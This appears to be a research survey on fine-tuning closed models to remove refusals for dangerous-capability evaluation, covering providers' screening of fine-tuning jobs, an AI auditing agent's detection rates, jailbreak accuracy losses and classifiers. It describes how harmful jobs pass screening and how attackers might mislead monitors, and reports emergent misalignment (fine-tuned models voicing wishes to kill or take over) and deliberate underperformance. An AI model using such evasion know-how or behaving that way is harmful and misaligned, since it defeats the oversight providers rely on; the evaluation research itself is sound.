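Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used a short training run and little harmful data. With settings tuned by the researchers, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score of one of the other models only from 0.56 to 0.41. These results may be relevant to closed models, because a customer of a fine-tuning service has less control over training than someone who holds the weights.

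Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a smaller set of tests, Hossain and colleagues found no sign that larger models resist tampering better. One attack reached 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Frontier models are probably much larger than either, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with size.

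O'Brien and colleagues had more success by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training updates on about 300 million tokens of such text, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred updates. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

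The contrast supports the idea that fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly because the model already has the knowledge it was refusing to share. It also means that a filtered model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, even after a tester has removed its refusals. But the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a tester who gives such a model no documents or search tools could underestimate what it can help someone do.

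## How developers screen fine-tuning jobs

Nobody yet has a reliable way to make refusals survive further training, so companies that sell fine-tuning also try to catch harmful jobs. They can check the customer, the training data, the finished model and how the customer uses it.

OpenAI sells fine-tuning of its own models, and Microsoft offers many of the same models through Azure. Amazon Bedrock hosts models from several developers, and Google offers its Gemini models through Vertex AI. Microsoft documents its checks on fine-tuning jobs in the most detail, while Google's checks are the hardest to determine.

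### Who may submit a job

Eligibility rules do little to separate harmless customers from harmful ones. OpenAI accepts jobs only from existing users because it is closing the service. According to Microsoft's fine-tuning guide, an Azure customer needs a subscription, which is free to open, and the right role in the account. Someone with the ordinary user role can train a model, but only an owner can deploy it (make it available to answer prompts). These roles do more to prevent mistakes by a customer's staff than to stop a customer from harming the public.

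Microsoft employees may read prompts and answers that the company's monitoring system has flagged. To protect their privacy, customers with highly confidential data can apply for an exemption from this review if they meet extra criteria. Nothing suggests that the exemption relaxes the checks on a training job.

### Scanning the training data

Microsoft scans the training file before training starts, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The scan covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

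Customers can't change these thresholds, even if they have permission to adjust the filters on the models they use. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to modify content filters, but whose job still failed because the data included violent material. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier, so removing them would not have helped.

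OpenAI publishes less about its scan. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's developer forum, reproduces the message a customer received when a file failed the scan. The message gives two possible reasons: too many of the examples violate OpenAI's usage policies, or the file is an attempt to make the model produce outputs that violate them. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them.

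Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, report a mismatch in the other direction. The public tool flagged 10.75% of the entries in HelpSteer, a dataset for making models more helpful, yet they trained a model on it through OpenAI's service. The public tool seems to be a poor guide to what OpenAI's own scan will block.

In another forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a harmless file as unsafe and had never explained what triggers such blocks. Complaints like this are hard to judge without seeing the data. OpenAI has a good reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would also help people get harmful files accepted. But vague rejections leave honest customers guessing which examples to change.

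### Testing the finished model

A scan that checks examples one by one can't show what a model will learn from all of them together. In the 2023 experiments, even everyday instruction data weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI and Microsoft also test the model after training.

OpenAI tests a finished model in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. If the model fails, the customer can see which categories it failed and retrain it with more data. Most of the categories concern offensive or distressing content, so an evaluator learns little from a pass or fail about the scientific and technical capabilities they want to measure.

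Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and checks for the same four types of harm that it looks for in the training file. If the model gives harmful answers too often, the customer can't deploy it but doesn't pay for the training. The guide that describes this test is rather old, since it lists GPT-4o and GPT-4 among the most advanced models available for fine-tuning. However, Microsoft's current privacy documentation still includes the test and states that the service logs only whether the model is deployable. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs the safety tests before releasing the partly trained version.

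The best evidence of how Bedrock screens fine-tuning jobs is a sentence about billing in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It warns that customers may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find that the model's responses conflict with its developer's licence terms or policies. This implies that AWS tests finished models, but the page gives no categories or thresholds and does not mention a scan of training files. The version of the page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud covers newer models and does not mention fine-tuning jobs. The checks may have changed, or the services in that region may just be different.

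In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that OpenAI and Bedrock screened fine-tuning jobs and that Vertex AI did not. OpenAI still does, and Bedrock probably does too. It is unclear whether Vertex AI has since added screening. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but customers choose whether to use it and configure it themselves, so it can't serve as a safety check on them. Google may run other checks that it doesn't describe there.

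Screening also hinders research on fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's training log for GPT-4o mini showed a safety evaluation. The paper calls this a responsible step, but notes that little can be concluded about the direct effect of fine-tuning on safety as a result. If outsiders can query only the models that passed, they will tend to underestimate how much fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

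The tests can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported that a dataset had passed OpenAI's tests but later failed them with the same settings and random seed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the failure was a false alarm. An evaluator repeating an earlier measurement could run into the same problem.

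### Monitoring and sanctions

A model that passes these tests still runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor how the customer uses it. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both original and fine-tuned models. It also looks for patterns across a customer's requests. According to Microsoft's description of its abuse monitoring, customers who produce a lot of severe content or repeatedly attempt jailbreaks are more likely to get a high abuse score. An AI model normally reviews a sample of the flagged material, and an employee may step in if the automated review's confidence is too low.

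If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Customers may lose access to the service if the abuse is severe or repeated. The chance to explain could help a legitimate evaluator, but only after the monitoring has flagged them.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a stricter procedure for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If a customer's product identifies its individual users, OpenAI can also delay a suspicious user's answers to run more checks, or block that user. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock individual users. It may impose these restrictions for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, two of the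 fields an evaluator is most likely to ask about.

It isn't clear how much of this procedure applies to fine-tuned models. OpenAI lists only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, which are older than GPT-5. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but for details it refers customers to the tests that follow training.

AWS may run its classifiers on fine-tuned models too, and it can share the resulting statistics, but not the prompts, with the companies that developed the models. If it suspects a violation, it may ask the customer for information and suspend access if the customer does not respond or comply. It has stricter rules for some newer models. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review anything the classifiers flag. An evaluator with sensitive questions would have to accept that AWS stores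 them.

On Google's service, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can adjust the thresholds of some filters but not others.

### An AI agent that audits jobs

Murphy and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmful jobs can pass these checks. Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough approach, in which an AI agent investigates each job before the provider releases the model. The agent can read the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. It decides what to look at next as it goes, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider blocks or reviews any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

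The researchers tested this on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks, and five were trained on harmless data, such as everyday instructions, facts about proteins and text in Kashmiri. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for the task. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

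A false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. Lowering the score at which a job counts as harmful catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so Egler and colleagues report detection at three false positive rates:

| What the agent could do | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
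| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read the data, question both models and run a standard safety test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Read the data, question both models and run a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| As in the row above, with summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| As in the row above, with the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

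At a 1% false positive rate, the agent with all these tools caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs (last row), while the agent that could only read the data caught 23.1%. The agent with all the tools caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The standard safety test, which reuses the requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, by itself caught only 19.4% of the harmful jobs at the same false positive rate.

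The 56.2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a 1% false alarm rate across 100 harmless audits is a single false alarm. If the researchers allow none, the same agent catches only 6.2%, probably because the scores bunch together. The 1% rate corresponds to a cutoff of 9, which 90 of the 160 harmful audits reached. If the agent gave only whole numbers, the one false alarm must also have scored 9, and excluding it means raising the cutoff to 10, which only 10 of the harmful audits reached.

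One audit can also change which set of tools looks best. Adding the ability to run code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but it makes almost no difference at 5%. Both versions also have an AUROC of 0.811, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful audit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Much of the increase at 1% therefore probably comes from one or two unusually high scores for harmless models rather than from the code tool.

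If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the false positive rate. The real uncertainty is greater because the audits cover only five harmless models. A commercial service would receive thousands of kinds of dataset that the agent has never been tested on.

Some of the false alarms were also partly right. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Rating the protein model as risky looks like a plain mistake, since the agent took its training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent may get harmful answers out of a harmless model and then attribute them to the fine-tuning.

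Combining several audits gave steadier results. In one version, a second agent read the reports of 10 separate audits and investigated further before giving a final score. When it could only read the training data and question both models, it caught 49.4% of the harmful jobs without a false alarm, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits would cost about $10, and the total with a final review would be less than a tenth of the job's price if the review is cheap. The agent with the full set of tools costs more than the simple version, but the paper doesn't give a figure.

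The detection rate also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% with the same two tools, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Egler and colleagues could not use the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse to inspect some of the dangerous material.

All three models are now well behind the frontier, and a current model might do much better. But the eight attacks were already public, and an attacker who knew about the agent could design a job to mislead it. The researchers failed to distract the agent themselves, though they expect a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. They conclude that attackers could still get past the agent frequently and that it needs more work before a provider can rely on it.

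### What a flag is worth

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates Egler and colleagues report, the agent would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 1 flag in 19 would be correct, and the agent would miss about 4 harmful jobs.

In general, if $p$ is the share of jobs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged job is harmful is

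$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, this comes to 5.3%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 of the 10,000 jobs are harmful. If 100 were, more than a third of the flags would be correct. The result depends just as much on the false positive rate. At 5.4%, the top of the confidence interval, the agent would flag about 540 harmless jobs, and only 1 flag in 97 would be correct.

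Using flags to select jobs for closer inspection is much more reasonable than automatically blocking every flagged job, which would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 6 attackers. The 106 flagged jobs are few enough for people to review or for the more expensive 10-audit procedure. Screening all 10,000 jobs at $1 each would cost about $10,000, compared with $1.2 million for the training itself at the study's average price.

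This would not help with the 4 harmful jobs that the agent missed. A provider could lower the cutoff to catch more of them, but going from a 1% to a 5% false positive rate raises detection only from 56.2% to 60.1%. In this example, that would catch less than half an additional harmful job and add about 400 false alarms.

### Testers look like attackers

In this calculation, a job is harmful because of what it does to the model, regardless of who submitted it. An outside evaluator who wants to measure dangerous capabilities is, like an attacker, trying to produce a model that no longer refuses. If 5 of the 10 harmful jobs came from evaluators, the agent would catch about 3 of theirs and 3 of the attackers'. An agent that caught 95% would stop nearly all the jobs from both groups.

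The agent's instructions are to check whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and, if it doesn't, whether its answers are specific and convincing enough to cause harm. This conflicts with the needs of an evaluator, who needs a model that complies and gives specific, convincing answers. A model that complies but gives vague or incoherent answers would get a lower risk score, but it would also be much less useful for measuring what the original model can do.

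Screening may catch evaluators more often than attackers. An attacker has good reason to disguise a job and try again if it fails, while a researcher who respects the provider's rules will probably do neither. The researcher also has more to lose, because a sanction against the account could stop the whole organisation's other work with the provider's models.

Screening can also distort the results of jobs that pass. If only mild changes get through, the model will still refuse some of the evaluator's questions, so a reassuring score may partly reflect the screening.

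Providers still have reason to screen fine-tuning jobs. Murphy and colleagues argue that until safeguards can resist tampering, offering a model for fine-tuning amounts to releasing a second version without safeguards. A provider that accepts this argument will want the strictest possible screening, or no public fine-tuning. But a provider can't tell from the training data or the finished model why someone wanted to remove the refusals, so if it wants to allow evaluators to do this, it has to know who they are, for instance by approving their access in advance.

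## How close a fine-tuned model comes to a helpful-only model

A fine-tuning job that gets through screening can produce a model that refuses less often than the public one, but that model isn't necessarily equivalent to the helpful-only version the developer tests. A good substitute must rarely refuse, be as capable as the original, and not have changed in any other way that affects the score. Most experiments with fine-tuning services have focused on how often the model answers, so there is much better evidence about willingness than about accuracy.

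### Helpful-only models made by developers

Even a developer's own helpful-only model may refuse some requests, so its test score can include a few refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training that follows pretraining, then rewarded the model for answering every query. This model never learned to refuse, whereas an outsider has to start from a finished model that did. But a helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, still refused in some domains, although it was often easier to jailbreak there than the public version.

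OpenAI has also removed refusals from a finished model, which is closer to an outsider's task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that an extra stage of reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up with only mild adjustment of the training settings, so removing refusals doesn't have to damage a model. But OpenAI could design the reward itself and didn't have to pass any screening, so a customer of a fine-tuning service, who has less control, may do worse.

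### The jailbreak tax

Getting a model to answer is not the same as getting its best answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure the loss as

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{bypass}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse the questions, and $A_{\text{bypass}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a method has been used to get around the refusals. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Because refused questions aren't counted, the tax doesn't depend on how often the method works, and a method that rarely works can still have a tax of zero.

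To calculate the tax, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Both are hard to get for dangerous subjects, so Nikolić and colleagues made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions on either biosecurity or maths, using a system prompt or fine-tuning. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and some harder competition maths. They then tried eight ways of getting around the refusals. The original models answered these questions normally, so the group could measure how much each method reduced accuracy.

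The worst prompt method reduced a model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, according to the paper's summary (91% in the detailed results). Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving about 8%. Methods that substantially reworded the request did the most damage. Fine-tuning preserved most of the model's accuracy in both subjects, as did some of the prompt methods. How often a method got an answer was a poor guide to how good the answer was.

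This result is encouraging for testers who want to use fine-tuning, but the conditions were favourable. The group had only just added the refusals, and it reversed them by training the model on ordinary questions and answers from the same subject, which in effect also prepared it for the test. A developer's safety training is more extensive, and testers may have no correct answers to dangerous questions to train on.

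The group also tested whether prompts alone could get past refusals that came from a developer's safety training. They reworded maths problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. The prompting methods lowered its accuracy by up to 26%, even though some of them got an answer more than 99% of the time.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in performance from fine-tuning. They removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The models scored about 55% to 85% on WMDP's biology questions, depending on their size, and removing their refusals made no significant difference. But another AI model rated the fine-tuned models' written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers.

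The difference probably comes from how the group scored the multiple-choice questions. They took the most probable letter for the first token as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. A tester who checked a fine-tuned model only in this way would have missed the damage.

Written answers lost less quality in larger models, so the loss may be small in a frontier model. When the group instead removed the refusal direction from the weights, which a customer of a fine-tuning service can't do, the quality of the answers barely changed.

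### FAR.AI's test of closed models

The most relevant evidence on closed models comes from the 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI. They fine-tuned the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which took about 1.5 to 4 hours per job, then gave each one 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that covers six categories of harm. GPT-4o mini scored each response from 0 to 1 based on whether the model had refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

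The most effective kind of fine-tuning consistently brought the models close to the maximum, with scores of 0.8 or more. The group also tried several well-known prompt methods without fine-tuning, which scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. This comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the group ran each prompt method only once and some work best over many attempts.

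Sixty requests are enough to show that a model has lost most of its refusals, but they can't show that it has lost all of them. If a model refused none of the 60, its true refusal rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 5%. The rate could be higher on the specialised questions an evaluator would ask.

To check whether fine-tuning damaged the models, the group gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU before and after it. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning the group tried. The group did not run this check on the Google and Anthropic models.

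The test also wasn't very sensitive. For a model that gets about 80% of 570 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The models were instructed to begin with the letter of the correct answer, and the group cut responses off at 100 tokens. The test therefore shows that the models kept most of their general knowledge, but provides little evidence about whether they could still reason through a difficult problem.

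Murphy and colleagues say that making a helpful-only version of GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total. If "helpful-only" means that the model rarely refuses, the StrongREJECT scores support that description well. The paper also describes the fine-tuned models as equally capable as the originals, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The group acknowledges that StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct or complete and that MMLU doesn't directly measure harmful capabilities. They think that because the models will now help with almost anything, the main question is how well they can do it.

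The experiment shows that someone could produce a compliant model from GPT-4.1 in an hour, but an evaluator could need considerably longer to establish whether that model was accurate enough for its scores to be meaningful.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how refusals and lost accuracy combine. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score on the whole test is

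$$S = (1-r)\,a.$$

Suppose a public model refuses 60% of the questions in a dangerous capability test and gets 70% of the rest right. After fine-tuning, it refuses only 5% but gets 63% of the rest right. The developer's helpful-only version refuses nothing and gets 70% right.

| Model | Questions refused | Accuracy on the rest | Score on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60% | 70% | 28% |
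| Fine-tuned | 5% | 63% | about 60% |
| Helpful-only | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The public model falls 42 percentage points short of the helpful-only score. Fine-tuning recovers almost 32 of them:

$$\frac{59.85 - 28}{70 - 28} \approx 0.76.$$

So the tester has closed about 76% of the gap. This is much better than testing the public model, but the score is still 10 points below the helpful-only version's. If the developer required stronger safeguards at a score of 65%, the fine-tuned model would pass as safe and the helpful-only version would not.

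Of the missing 10 points, 3.5 come from the remaining refusals and almost 7 from the jailbreak tax, which is 10% here. Training harder to remove the last refusals could raise the score by little more than 3 points, and the score would fall if the extra training lowered accuracy from 63% to below 60%. A tester who looked only at the refusal rate would think the model had improved. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B lost most of its accuracy in this way.

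Dombrowski and colleagues use a similar product to estimate dangerous capabilities in practice. They multiply the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. This avoids the need to publish dangerous questions with their answers. But they point out that the estimate will be too high if the model is less capable on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

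### Estimating the score an outsider can't see

In the example, the developer knows that the helpful-only version scores 70%, but an outsider knows only how the public model did on the 40% of questions it answered.

If the original model could have got 80% of the refused questions right, the helpful-only score would be 76% and fine-tuning would have closed 66% of the gap. If it could have got only 60% of them right, the helpful-only score would be 64% and fine-tuning would have closed 88% of the gap. The outsider would see the same results in both cases.

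Harmless questions from the same field can help, because the public model answers them. The tester can put them to the model before and after fine-tuning and calculate the jailbreak tax directly. Suppose the original gets 80% right and the fine-tuned model 72%. The tax is then 10%, and if it is the same for dangerous questions, the tester can correct the fine-tuned model's accuracy for it:

$$\frac{63\%}{1 - 0.10} = 70\%.$$

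This recovers the helpful-only score only because the example assumes that fine-tuning lowers accuracy by the same proportion on both sets of questions. If fine-tuning had lowered the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions by a fifth, the true score would be about 79%, and the tester would have no way to tell. This could be a problem with safe-completions, because the tester can't use harmless questions to check whether fine-tuning has restored the missing details.

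The tester also needs many harmless questions. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 percentage points with 200 questions, which is as large as the drop, and just under 4 points with 1,000. Both models get the same questions, so comparing them question by question would narrow these margins somewhat.

The most direct solution would be for the developer to share the missing figure or the model. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training so that they can measure the tax on genuinely harmful tasks. An evaluator with that access would no longer need to fine-tune a substitute, but comparing fine-tuned and helpful-only versions of a few models would still show how far to trust fine-tuning where no helpful-only version is available. None of the experiments described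 here compares a model fine-tuned through a public service with the developer's own helpful-only version.

### Prompting without fine-tuning

A tester who could get around refusals with prompts alone and lose little accuracy would have less reason to fine-tune. In the Llama experiments, the results depended heavily on the method. A more recent Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they also depend on the model. The study applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

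The 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 was measured at maximum thinking effort, where the model reasons at length before answering. Averaging the paper's results at standard settings gives a loss of about 11%. At maximum effort, the loss also varied widely between benchmarks. On CloningScenarios, which asks about multi-step laboratory work with DNA, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about a quarter. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5%.

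More capable models lost less accuracy with almost every jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models often failed to work out what the question was. Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models, but they tested an older generation and mostly different jailbreaks. The two studies also calculate accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the total number of questions in the benchmark, so unanswered questions lower a model's accuracy.

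These losses would probably be larger for a tester who used a jailbreak without much preparation. The Anthropic group asked each question in ten ways, with and without a jailbreak, and reported whichever way gave the best result on the benchmark. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time.

A jailbreak that causes little loss of accuracy is also no use if it doesn't work. The study measured the loss on harmless questions, and most of the jailbreaks it tested couldn't get harmful requests past Anthropic's current classifiers. One automated attack was a clear exception. It evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

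The study recommends that developers not assume that jailbreaks will make a frontier model much less capable. Evaluators may therefore have less reason to fine-tune the best models than they had with GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. How much less is unclear, because the study tested only Claude and didn't test fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still has a practical advantage, because evaluators can give the test questions unchanged to a model that no longer refuses, but may have to adapt a jailbreak to every new kind of task.

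### Lost reasoning and tool skills

A model can keep its knowledge and still get worse at using it. When jailbroken, the Claude models lost an average of 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, which requires a lot of reasoning. They lost 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between reasoning and larger accuracy losses as suggestive, because it rests on only five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

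They also ran a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating parts of open-ended biology tasks to other agents. They used a helpful-only version, so ordinary refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by an average of 40%, although one reduced it by less than 2% and another by about 76%. They had to adapt the jailbreaks to this setting, and the agents followed the adapted instructions only part of the time, so a better adaptation might have lowered the score less.

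These figures don't apply directly to fine-tuning, because it doesn't require a complicated prompt. But fine-tuning could still damage reasoning if the training examples give their answers immediately, since the model may learn to answer without working through the problem first.

In the Anthropic results without jailbreaks, being able to reason before answering improved the models' scores by only about 1 percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, but by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. A fine-tuned model that had stopped reasoning would therefore score almost as well on the multiple-choice knowledge tests that researchers usually run, but could lose a quarter or more of its accuracy on difficult science problems.

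There is even less evidence on tool use. Murphy and colleagues tested question answering, and name agents as an area for further work. A tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or plan laboratory work should therefore give both the original and the fine-tuned model harmless tasks that need the same tools and about as many steps. If the fine-tuned model does much worse than the original on these, its failure at the dangerous task is weak evidence that the original would fail too.

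### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then responded maliciously to unrelated questions, such as by expressing a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

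The rate depends a lot on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

This matters for capability tests because they depend on the model trying to answer correctly. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, misaligned answers increased by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA. A model like this might give a wrong answer to a question it could have got right. The distortion could be even worse in a test of whether a model would do harm on its own initiative, because the tester might attribute to the original model a tendency that the fine-tuning created.

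Removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o 44 questions designed to bring out misalignment, and its misalignment score was 7%. The misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the researchers saw no general malice. Training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, did cause broad misalignment, while training on good advice in the same subjects did not. The helpful-only and ordinary models became about equally misaligned after training on bad advice, so whether a model refused requests beforehand seems to have made little difference.

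A model that a tester has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests doesn't quite match either case, because it is learning to be helpful, but to someone with bad intentions. These experiments don't show how often such a model becomes misaligned, so the tester would have to check.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the problem was less common than the early results suggested. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each twice with different random seeds, and only two became misaligned both times. But those two had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. The closed models that evaluators most want to test may well be that large or larger.

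The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early in the same way, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Customers of OpenAI's service can also lower the learning rate, although nobody has shown that this works equally well when the task is to comply with harmful requests.

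A quick check for misalignment may not find it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, after training on data that included some insecure code, appeared aligned in standard tests but became misaligned when the system prompt was about coding. GPT-4.1 also gave more misaligned answers in contexts related to coding. A cybersecurity evaluation is such a context, so a tester who checked the model only in ordinary conversation could miss misalignment that affects the results.

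Two models trained in the same way can also turn out differently. Three of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned with one random seed but not with the other. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured harmfulness in five similarly fine-tuned copies of a model to account for this variation. It also found that GPT-4o mini, after training on a public dataset of everyday instructions, produced threats and insults that the original had not, though it still refused most harmful requests. A tester can guard against unusual runs by training several copies and comparing their scores. At FAR.AI's average of about $50 per job, three copies would cost about $150, which is little compared with the cost of a serious evaluation.

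### Classifiers that stay on

Because the provider's safety classifiers still run after fine-tuning, a model may produce a full answer that the tester never sees.

In the worked example, suppose a classifier blocks a fifth of the answers that the fine-tuned model gives, but none of the public model's, because the public model already refuses the most dangerous questions. The score falls from about 60% to about 48%:

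$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.63 \approx 0.48.$$

Fine-tuning would then close 47% of the gap instead of 76%, even though the model hasn't changed. If the classifier blocked half the answers, the score would be about 30%, hardly better than the public model's.

Classifiers don't seem to have been a serious obstacle in FAR.AI's 2025 experiments, which used older models. Those models could hardly have scored near the maximum if a filter had blocked many of their answers. But Anthropic's current classifiers stopped nearly all harmful biology requests made with most of the jailbreaks in its 2026 study, and they would presumably also stop many of the plain answers that an evaluator wants from a fine-tuned model.

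A blocked answer doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, so the tester should count it separately from refusals and wrong answers if the service lets them tell the difference. As with refusals, the tester can't use the answers that get through to judge how well the model did on the blocked ones.

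## What fine-tuning adds beyond removing refusals

A model that no longer refuses can still score below its ability. It may misunderstand the format of a test, stop too early on a long task or deliberately underperform. Training on the task itself can sometimes correct this, so a fine-tuning service could help testers even with questions the public model already answers. But a higher score after training doesn't necessarily show that the model already had the ability, because it may have learned the answers from the training data.

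### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the best result knows that the model can do at least that well. A better prompt may exist, but nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

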